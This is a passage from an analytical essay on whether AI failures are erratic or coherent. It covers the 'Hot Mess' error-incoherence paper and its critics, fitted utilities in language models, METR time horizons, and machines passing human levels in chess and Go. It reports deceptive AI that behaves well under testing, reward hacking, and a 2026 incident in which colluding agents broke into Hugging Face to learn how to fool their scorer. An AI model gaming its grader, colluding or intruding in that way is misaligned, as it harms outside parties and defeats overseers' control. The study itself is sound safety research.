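### Longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors

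Error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. This held for every main task and leading model, and Hägele and colleagues call it their most robust finding.

One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought the result was obvious, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are variance. But the measure counts a mistake as variance only if the model doesn't keep repeating it. In the worked example, a harder question that only raised p from 0.1 to 0.4 would lower error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.6. So more mistakes alone can't explain the trend, and something about long attempts must make their errors less repetitive.

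Accuracy was lower on questions that took longer, so long reasoning might be a sign of difficulty rather than a cause of inconsistency. To check this, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting each model's attempts at its median length. The longer attempts differed only slightly in accuracy but had much higher error-incoherence. On the software task, attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

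This rules out differences between questions, but not every other explanation. In *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper*, a second critic suggests that a short chain of plausible reasoning can justify fewer of the answer options than a long one can. If so, the question itself would make long attempts less consistent with each other than short ones, whichever model did the reasoning.

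Experiments that change the length of reasoning are better evidence about causes, but their results differ. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself made errors erratic, error-incoherence should have risen. They also cite a 2025 study by Ghosal and colleagues, in which inserting the word "Wait" to make models reason for longer made their answers vary more. The two results are compatible if useful extra reasoning helps a model correct its mistakes and forced extra reasoning gives it chances to abandon a good answer. When a model reasons for longer without intervention, its reasoning may already have gone wrong.

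Models may also lose track of instructions they read much earlier. In *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong writer predicts that this explains most of the inconsistency on long tasks. The writer distinguishes it from failing to look for information that was easy to get, and from having poorly calibrated values. To test the prediction, the writer proposes taking failed attempts and repeating the forgotten instruction just before the fatal decision. If the model then acts correctly, forgetting was the cause. Nobody seems to have run this test on the data. Bad values are also an awkward explanation for inconsistency, because a model with settled bad values would fail the same way each time and so show bias.

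Whether this variation would persist in more capable systems depends on its cause. Better memory might remove errors that come from forgetting, but variation that comes from the questions would remain wherever long arguments can support more than one answer.

### Larger models

Bias² and variance, the two parts of the error, both fall as models grow, and error-incoherence rises only if variance falls more slowly than bias². In an invented example, both start at 1, and a model ten times larger has a quarter of the bias². If its variance falls to an eighth, error-incoherence falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If its variance falls only to a half, error-incoherence rises to 0.67, even though the total error has fallen by more than 60 per cent.

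Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. As Qwen3 models got larger, their bias fell at about the same rate in every group, but their variance fell quickly on the questions with short reasoning and slowly on those with the longest. Larger models therefore had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest. The result was similar on the hardest GPQA questions.

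The team also tested Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, which support this less clearly. In his critique, RobertM points out that as Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, its error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. Llama 3 didn't show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions. He thinks the increases for Qwen3 look like noise. Length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

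A member of the research team replied in the discussion that greater intelligence was robustly associated with more incoherent errors in two of three settings, and that the relationship was mixed in the third. But the first two settings are the 2023 survey of opinions and an artificial task with tiny models. Only the third measured real language models answering questions. The evidence better supports the reply's more cautious statement that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors on fixed tasks more coherent.

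The split between easy and hard questions could arise from how models learn. On an easy question, a small model may have learned enough to be right most of the time, with random errors. A larger model gets nearly all such questions right, so the errors that remain are mostly ones it makes every time. On a hard question, a small model may give the same plausible wrong answer on every attempt, while a larger one avoids it half the time, which turns bias into variance.

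If so, rising error-incoherence is a stage models pass through before they master a type of question. A still larger model would answer most of today's hard questions reliably, and its error-incoherence on them could fall again. Researchers could check this by testing much larger models on the same questions. The experiments used models available in the summer of 2025, and nobody appears to have published a replication on newer ones.

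### A model trained to walk downhill

Hägele and colleagues also built an artificial test of whether a model acquires the right goal before or after it becomes good at pursuing goals. They wrote a program that starts somewhere on the side of a bowl and moves to the bottom in steps of equal length. The bowl was a mathematical function in four dimensions, with 50 times more curvature in one direction than in another. They then trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate the program from about 80 million recorded steps.

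Afterwards each network walked 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias and variance both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster. Error-incoherence rose along the walk for networks of every size, but it levelled off at a lower value for the small ones because they lost the path and got stuck.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. This would be reassuring if it were true of AI in general, because a system would have the right aim before it became competent enough to do much damage with a wrong one.

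But this task gave the networks little opportunity to learn a wrong aim. Every recorded walk led to the bottom of the same bowl, so the data didn't suggest any other goal, whereas real training data often do. A commenter on RobertM's critique mentions an agent that was supposed to collect a coin in a video game but learned to travel to the right instead. It had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so both goals earned the same reward. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it, competently and consistently pursuing the wrong aim. RobertM objects more generally that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had it and used it for something else.

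The meaning of "variance" is also a problem here. The networks always chose their most likely next symbol, so two walks from the same starting point would have been identical. The variance apparently has to come from differences between starting points. A network that always stopped two steps short of the bottom would make the same kind of mistake every time. But if it started equally often on every side, its finishing points would average out at the bottom, giving it no bias and an error-incoherence of 1.

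### Averaging several answers

Variance is often easier to remove from a model's error than bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divided the variance by E, as statistical theory predicts, and didn't change the bias.

For the model that errs 40 per cent of the time, bias² is 0.32 and variance is 0.48. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.12 and error-incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.27. Averaging 32 cuts them to 0.015 and about 0.04, and reduces the total error from 0.8 to about 0.34. Averaging more answers can't reduce the total below the bias² of 0.32. A majority vote would do better on this question, because the right answer is the more common one. On a question where the model was wrong 60 per cent of the time, voting would almost always make it wrong.

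The team notes that averaging is impractical for an agent whose actions are irreversible. But the agent can still draft an email 32 times, compare the drafts and send one. A system with plenty of computation could do this before any important decision. A superhuman AI might therefore act consistently even if its individual lines of thought are erratic, though averaging would not correct a mistake that they all share.

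### The dispute over the word "coherence"

In a February 2026 critique, RobertM mainly objected that error-incoherence has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence, and that the paper and its publicity switched between the two meanings. He imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Almost all of its error is variance, so it is extremely error-incoherent, yet it hardly ever fails. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. He sees no reason to think the first model couldn't pursue goals that conflict with human interests.

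A commenter added that good strategy sometimes requires randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whom nobody can exploit chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability, so her moves vary from game to game even though her policy is fixed and sensible. Variation between attempts is therefore not always disorder. Her randomness would count as error only if researchers scored her individual moves rather than how often she wins.

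In the discussion, a member of the team accepted much of the criticism. They called the term "coherence" confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They listed other kinds of coherence that the experiments had not studied, including how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within one attempt resemble each other. They also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for alignment, especially for superintelligence. A later reply included an apology for sloppy passages in the blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper.

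The revised paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in its title measure and in most of its appendices. The abstract Hägele and colleagues submitted to the conference said that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, while the revised abstract says that the models' failures do. In the revised blog post, they call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, and add that they can measure bias only where the right answer is well defined. But the revised abstract still predicts that future AIs will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, and renaming the measure adds no evidence for that prediction.

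The second reply defended the link to alignment by arguing that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on how that error divides between bias and variance. We therefore can't infer from their efforts to build systems for long tasks what the remaining failures will look like. This fairly answers the claim that commercial pressure makes the question pointless. It also limits what we can conclude from the result, because a model could become much better at pursuing long-term goals while variance caused a larger share of its errors.

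The two sides also disagreed about deceptive AI, which behaves well under testing and pursues its own aims later. RobertM complained that the paper basically assumes such systems away. The reply was that a deceptive system produces the same unwanted outcome consistently, so the measure would record its failures as bias. That is correct for failures that researchers observe. But a deceptive system that answered honestly throughout testing, apart from random slips on 1 per cent of questions, would score 0.99 on the measure, the same as an honest system with the same slips. The two would differ only on a task that gave the deceptive system a reason to betray its users and that it did not recognise as a test.

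### Extending the trends to superhuman systems

In the second reply, the team member also defended extrapolation itself. Modern AI grew out of the discovery that a model's total error falls along a smooth curve as the model gets larger, and researchers can often use small models to predict the error of much bigger ones. The team member expects measured relationships between bias and variance to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

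A ratio is harder to extrapolate than a total because its trend can reverse when either part stops falling. Hägele and colleagues describe one way this could happen. Part of a model's bias comes from failing to do what its training rewarded, and this should shrink as the model improves. Another part comes from training that rewarded the wrong thing, and this would remain in a more capable model. They believe their own tasks contained little of the second kind, but worry that it would come to dominate wherever developers specify an objective badly.

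The table extends the earlier invented example, in which every tenfold increase in size divides bias² by four and variance by two. The last column adds a fixed 0.05 to bias² to represent a flaw in the training objective.

| Tenfold increases in size | Error-incoherence, sound objective | Error-incoherence, flawed objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
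| 5 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.07 |

With the flawed objective, very capable systems would eventually fail in nearly the same way every time. A researcher who tested models over only the first two increases might instead expect very capable systems to fail erratically, because error-incoherence would rise in both columns. The flaw would be easy to miss, since it accounts for less than 3 per cent of the error at the start.

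A mistake in an answer key has the same effect. Suppose one question in 100 has the wrong answer marked as correct, and a model always gives the true answer to that question but makes random errors on the others. Its error-incoherence is about 0.82 if it makes those errors 10 per cent of the time, 0.49 at 1 per cent, and 0.09 at 0.1 per cent. The measured trend for a nearly perfect model would therefore mostly reflect the quality of the test. Problems that no human can solve may have no answer key.

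One commenter gave the best argument that the results still bear on misaligned superintelligence. A common fear is that an AI's general competence will carry over to new situations better than its good aims do. Such an AI would usually succeed at pursuing its aims, so its failures by human standards would be consistent. If models in unfamiliar situations mostly fail inconsistently, that is some evidence against the fear. The commenter called it extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems. That seems right, because most of these tasks tested whether a model could find a right answer and gave it no competing aim to pursue.

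The finding about length is a better basis for forecasting, because developers will give more capable systems longer tasks. An AI that runs a research programme for a year may well fail in ways that a second run would not repeat. Error-incoherence doesn't measure how often such failures would happen or how much harm they would do. It also doesn't protect against reward hacking, which a system can do the same way on every attempt.

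## Consistent preferences and long tasks in AI systems

Researchers can test how well a language model's preferences fit together by checking whether its choices contradict each other, as economists do with people. Error-incoherence can't measure this because there is no correct answer to whether a model should prefer a pet parrot to a pet goldfish. Researchers can also measure how long a task the model can finish, which shows whether it can coordinate many actions towards one result.

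### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". Each model answered every question separately, so it couldn't stay consistent by remembering its earlier choices.

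The team asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model picks one outcome over the other. They then gave every outcome a bell curve of utility, with an average μ and a variance σ². The fitted probability that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose every outcome has a variance of 0.5, a parrot is worth one unit more than a goldfish, and a goldfish is worth one unit more than a stick insect. The model should then pick the parrot over the goldfish 84 per cent of the time, the goldfish over the stick insect 84 per cent of the time, and the parrot over the stick insect 98 per cent of the time. If it usually picks the stick insect over the parrot, no set of utilities fits all three results.

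The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the fit has only 1,000 numbers to adjust, so a model full of contradictions would make choices that the fitted utilities couldn't predict. When Mazeika and colleagues tested the utilities on comparisons left out of the fit, the predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Cycles like the one in the scholar's preferences among her three contracts were also rarer in those models. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. With 20.7 million possible sets, that could still mean as many as 200,000 cycles, so someone looking for a money pump might well find one.

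### What forced choices can create or hide

The format can create some of this order by itself. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't answer that it has no preference, and many simple rules for choosing produce a perfect ranking. A program that always picked the longer description would never produce a cycle. Similarly, a person in the Dutch budget experiment could get a perfect score by putting every point into the first account. A language model might rank descriptions by how pleasant they sound.

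Some of the other tests are harder to explain this way. When Mazeika and colleagues offered gambles, more capable models valued each gamble closer to the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. This also held when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. In another test, a situation could lead to a good or a bad ending, and more capable models valued it more in line with its likely ending. The effect disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. Pleasant wording could explain part of the result for gambles, since an even chance of something good sounds about half as good, but it doesn't explain why realistic probabilities matter.

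Fitted utilities match unprompted choices less closely. The team asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and compared each answer with the utilities of all the options. The largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60 per cent of the time. This is probably far above chance for a question with many possible answers, but a model's fitted ranking still often failed to predict its free choices.

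The order of the options causes a different problem. If a model always answers "A", asking in both orders gives each outcome half the votes, so the habit looks like random choice in the analysis. A small model might have clear preferences that this habit hides. Part of the reported rise in consistency could then come from larger models losing the habit rather than from their preferences becoming more orderly.

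Combining the two orders can also make a capable model look more coherent than it is. Suppose a model chooses whichever option is listed first when two outcomes are close in value. In the fit, the model appears nearly indifferent between them, which is consistent. But a trader who always listed the new item first could get the model to swap a parrot for a goldfish and back again, charging a penny each time.

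A model's choices can also fit one utility function well while conflicting with what the model says it believes. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people over another's if asked outright.

Mazeika and colleagues' results on patience suggest that more capable models may be less consistent in one way. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. The choices of more capable models followed a hyperbolic curve more closely, as people's choices tend to. In an invented example, a model divides the value of a reward by 1 + 0.25t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 today to $1,200 next month, because the later sum is worth only $960 to it. But it prefers $1,200 in 13 months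 to $1,000 in 12 months, since these are worth $282 and $250. If it still discounts the same way a year later, it will switch to the $1,000. An agent that discounts by a fixed percentage each month never reverses its choice like this. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise, correctly, that hyperbolic discounting also gives considerable weight to the distant future. But their test could not have detected such a reversal, because one of the two sums was always available immediately. They also left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

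More capable models had more similar utilities, probably because their training data overlaps, the team thinks. If so, models may become consistent by learning a ranking that human writing already contains. That mechanism gives little reason to expect the same consistency about outcomes people have never written about, which a superhuman AI might have to compare.

### How long a task an AI can finish

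METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has skilled people complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how their success rate falls on tasks that take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which this curve falls to 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, because agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

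A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand copies of a model could each solve one. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new fault. This requirement makes the time horizon a reasonable measure of absolute coherence, at least for this kind of work.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes. The horizon was about an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 that November and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so the last figure shows only that the model had reached the limit of the test.

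The growth in time horizons is more certain than the exact figures. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent (METR, 2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

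Equal multiples of human time also do not mean equal increases in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises with length beyond that. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If anything, this makes the later progress more impressive.

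Another objection is that METR's original tasks were unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Ramez Naam's November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on such tasks with OpenAI's data on its own research work. He finds that between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

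METR added longer and more open-ended tasks that month. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in abilities useful for AI research, but also growing difficulty in measuring them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models were weaker at work that needed judgement. When they had to design new tests of AI, for example, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Weak judgement and losing track of a task are different problems, but either could stop a system from finishing a long project that nobody has specified in advance.

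### A constant chance of failing

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that AI agents succeed less often at longer tasks because they have the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. An agent that completes a one-hour task half the time would then complete a two-hour task a quarter of the time and a three-hour task an eighth of the time, much as a radioactive substance decays. This would happen if a task were a series of steps and failing any one of them meant failing the task.

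METR's data can test the model. If the chance of success halves over each period of length T, an agent completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/T). This probability is 0.8 when t/T = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.322. The agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, should therefore be about a third of its 50% horizon, T.

The table applies this to four models. The figures for METR's newer task set come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists values from METR's data file.

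| Model and set of tasks | 50% horizon (minutes) | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original | 59 | 19 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original | 289 | 93 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, newer | 294 | 95 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2, newer | 354 | 114 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, newer | 720 | 232 | 70 |

The prediction was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Ord had data for, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it was more than three times the measured value on the original tasks. Opus 4.5 could do nearly five hours of work half the time, so the constant-rate model implies that it should fail about 6 per cent of 27-minute tasks. Its measured failure rate was 20 per cent, so someone who knew only the five-hour figure might reasonably overestimate how reliably it does half an hour of work.

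The size of the gap is uncertain. On the newer tasks, the 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 80% horizon runs from 21 to 105 minutes, which includes the predicted 95 minutes. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found adds to the uncertainty. Tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard there, so a small change in the success rate can move the 80% horizon a long way. But the measured value is below the prediction in every row, and Kwa, West and colleagues also found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

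A rival account, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, treats an attempt at a task like a chess game between the agent and the task, with the task's rating set by its length. In the simplest version, an agent's odds of success equal its 50% horizon divided by the task's length, so its 80% horizon should be a quarter of its 50% horizon. This fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost exactly, but for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks it predicts an 80% horizon of 72 minutes, which is still far too high.

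Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a reanalysis of METR's data in which every model's chance of failing per minute seemed to fall as tasks went on. People showed the same pattern more strongly. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6 per cent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 per cent.

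However, an agent's failure rate can seem to fall as tasks get longer even if it is constant within each task. Suppose 40 per cent of tasks suit an agent badly, so that its chance of success halves with every 30 minutes of task length, while on the other 60 per cent it halves with every 18 hours. Over the whole set, the agent's 50 and 80 per cent horizons are about 286 and 28 minutes, very close to those of Opus 4.5 on the original tasks. The longest tasks it completes are nearly all ones that suit it, so it looks more dependable as tasks get longer. Ord noted this possibility in 2025, and also pointed out that mixing people of different abilities could explain the human curve.

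Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this. When an agent's success falls with task length as gradually as it does for most recent models, the curve could come from a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeating the same task can help distinguish these possibilities, because differences between tasks make repeated runs more likely to have the same outcome. In the example, the agent completes about half of five-hour tasks. If it had a 50 per cent chance of completing each one, two runs of the same task would both succeed 25 per cent of the time, but here both would succeed about 41 per cent of the time.

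In METR's tests on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon of about two hours, the model succeeded on every run for roughly a third of tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had a 50 per cent chance of success, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3 per cent of the time. Much of the unreliability on long tasks therefore comes from differences between tasks, and less from the agent randomly losing track of what it is doing. This is consistent with Hägele and colleagues' finding that models' errors vary more on longer tasks, because an agent can fail every run of the same task but in different ways.

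Zhao found no evidence in the repeated runs that the failure rate falls during a task. For five leading models on METR's original tasks, the runs suggested that it rises, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. That result depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and it disappears on the newer tasks if the analysis includes only those whose length METR measured by timing people. The apparent rise could also mean that difficulty for a machine grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

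These disagreements matter most for work that needs very high reliability. If Opus 4.5 fails at a constant rate, its 99% horizon is about four minutes. If its success rate instead follows a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the model's two measured horizons on the original tasks, its 99% horizon is about seven seconds. Neither figure is reliable, because METR has too few very short tasks to measure 99% success. But they show that we can tell little from a 50% horizon about whether a system could be left to run a power plant.

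Some direct evidence suggests that agents have become better at staying on course. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked. The models still struggled when they lacked clear feedback on whether they were succeeding, or when they had to look for information themselves.

### The agents at Hugging Face

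In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

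Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They set out to fool the program that would score them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They kept this up for days, and their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own score but would help the others, though the recruiters often chose agents with little time left on their tasks.

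The group was also disorderly. Agents duplicated each other's work and sometimes clashed, and activity fell sharply after many runs ended, including those of the main coordinators. Like the software firm with two rival messaging apps, the agents wasted a lot of effort but achieved things that probably none of them could have done alone. When one agent reported an important advance, another reproduced it before hundreds more adopted it, and checks like this can make a group steadier than its members.

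This is strong evidence against the idea that AI systems are too scattered to pursue an unsanctioned aim for long. However, the aim was narrow and came from the task the agents had been given. Nothing in the records that Wijk and colleagues describe suggests that the agents had a plan before the test or would have carried one into their next task.

In the same investigation, Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attacking agents, to analyse more than a thousand transcripts. They report that it made errors and poor judgement calls that they didn't notice for some time, and that a reasonable person with the same instructions would have avoided most of them. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so the report may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. A model can help to sustain an attack for days and still be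 an unreliable analyst, because the attack needed only some of many attempts to work, while a single mistake can spoil a report.

The incident can't show how often AI agents behave this way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and those that never found the messages may have acted differently. The 700 attackers also influenced each other, so they are closer to one case than to 700 independent ones. The investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

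### Whether coherence has risen

Absolute coherence has clearly risen with capability. The 50% time horizon grew more than 270-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, and no plausible error in the human completion times could explain that. Selecting for systems that finish tasks would produce this increase, so it should continue for as long as developers can train and test AI on longer work.

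The evidence on relative coherence is weaker. An agent that completes half of 12-hour tasks but reaches 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of up to 70 minutes may be failing to apply abilities it has. It may instead lack an ability that some of the shorter tasks need, in which case coordinating its abilities better wouldn't help.

Among the models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, all from early 2025 or before, more capable models had more consistent preferences, although the question format may explain some of the trend. Consistent answers to one-line questions don't show that a model would act on the same preferences during a week-long task. Researchers could test this by estimating a model's utilities, then giving it long tasks with several acceptable endings and recording which ones it brings about.

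## What happened when machines passed the human range in single skills

Nobody can yet test forecasts about AI that is superhuman at nearly everything. But machines passed the best people at chess and Go years ago, so we can check which human patterns still held beyond the human range in those games.

### How wide the human range is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, pictures minds on a line, with a mouse near one end, a chimpanzee some way along, and the "village idiot" and Einstein much further on, almost touching. If he is right, a machine would cross the human range almost at once, and people would have little time to study machines of roughly their own ability. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, writes in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* that, on this view, AI might match an average person on 1 January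 2040 and Einstein the next day.

One argument is that all human brains are nearly identical, so getting a machine from the level of the least able human to that of the most able should take little extra engineering. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) replies with an analogy to a yard of rocket cars built to the same design, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. A mechanic could fix one of those in an afternoon, but an inventor whose first car reaches two miles an hour may be two centuries of work away from a rocket car. The least able humans may similarly be damaged copies of a very good design, since harmful mutations keep appearing and selection takes time to remove them. A machine that matched their performance would not have that underlying design to repair.

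AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* looks at performance instead of brains and concludes that the human range is wide. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

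These gaps are much larger than the factor of two or three that Wechsler found for abilities with natural units. Both findings could be right, because small advantages multiply. If a discovery takes five steps and one researcher is 60 per cent better than another at each, she will be about ten times as productive. People can therefore differ little in basic abilities but greatly in the work they produce. Training also widens the range, and AI Impacts warns that it is unclear how much of the variation comes from underlying ability.

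Alexander found Yudkowsky's picture persuasive until he saw this evidence, and he tries several ways to reconcile the two. One is that brains may be so specialised for other things that they play chess very inefficiently. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds a slow one out of the game's blocks. A bad chess player might likewise be using a tiny part of what her brain can do.

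Another possibility is that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences between people are large. On one invented scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the least able human 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that gained four points a year would match the chimpanzee after five years, but would take more than 37 years to get from the least able human to Einstein.

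Alexander also suggests that machines are far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others. He is puzzled that the average so often falls within the human range. One of his readers had a good answer, which is that people only hold contests between humans and machines where both have a chance, and so don't hold them for tasks like spreadsheet calculations.

### How long machines took to cross it

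Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts what share of the points each will score when they play each other. A player rated 200 higher should score about 76 per cent. Beginners are rated around 800, and the highest human rating is 2882, reached by Magnus Carlsen in 2014.

According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program played at beginner level in 1957, and the best program's rating passed that of every human in 2006. The 1957 figure is poorly sourced. Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that AI took more than 30 years to cross that range. Image classification went much faster. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that AI took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet,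 a large collection of labelled photographs.

The quickest case is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. Leading AI models scored about 3 per cent in May 2025. By February 2026 the top score was 84.6 per cent, while people averaged 60 per cent.

| Skill | What machines crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
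| Checkers | Good amateur to world class | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | About 3 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Far below the average person to well above | About 9 months |

The last row covers less of the human range than the chess row does. ARC-AGI-2 includes only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so the best people could together solve all of them, and a machine that beats the average has not necessarily beaten the best. The nine months also exclude the years of work before the test existed, when the models that took it were already learning from vast amounts of data.

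The time a machine takes to cross the human range depends on how fast it improves as well as on how wide the range is. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that each tenfold increase in a chess program's computing power was associated with a gain of about 242 Elo points. Crossing the range from 800 to 2882 at that rate takes between eight and nine tenfold increases. Chess programs' computing power grew by 38 per cent a year, so without the better methods that programmers also found, the crossing would have taken about 61 years. If computing power had grown fourfold a year, the crossing would have taken about 14 years. The slow progress in chess is therefore weak evidence that a machine would spend decades within the human range today, because developers can increase computing power much faster.

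### More computation still brought stronger play

Within the human range, chess programs gained a roughly constant number of rating points for every tenfold increase in computing power. The team that built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, expected 200 points per tenfold increase and used that figure to plan the hardware they would need. Thompson and colleagues later estimated a similar gain, 242 points, using programs from 1957 to 2019, many of them much stronger than any human. For Go, they estimated 246 points.

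*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model (2022)*, by Neumann and Gros, explains what such a line means. If two players share the points in a game in proportion to their strengths, and ratings rise in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, then strength grows as a power of computation. At 242 rating points per tenfold increase, ten times the computation multiplies strength by about four, so a program should take about four of every five game points against a version of itself with a tenth of the computation.

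A plausible explanation for this comes from the structure of the game. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means considering 10,000 sequences, and looking five ahead means considering 100,000. Each extra move of foresight therefore requires ten times the computation, whether the program plays like a beginner or far better than the world champion.

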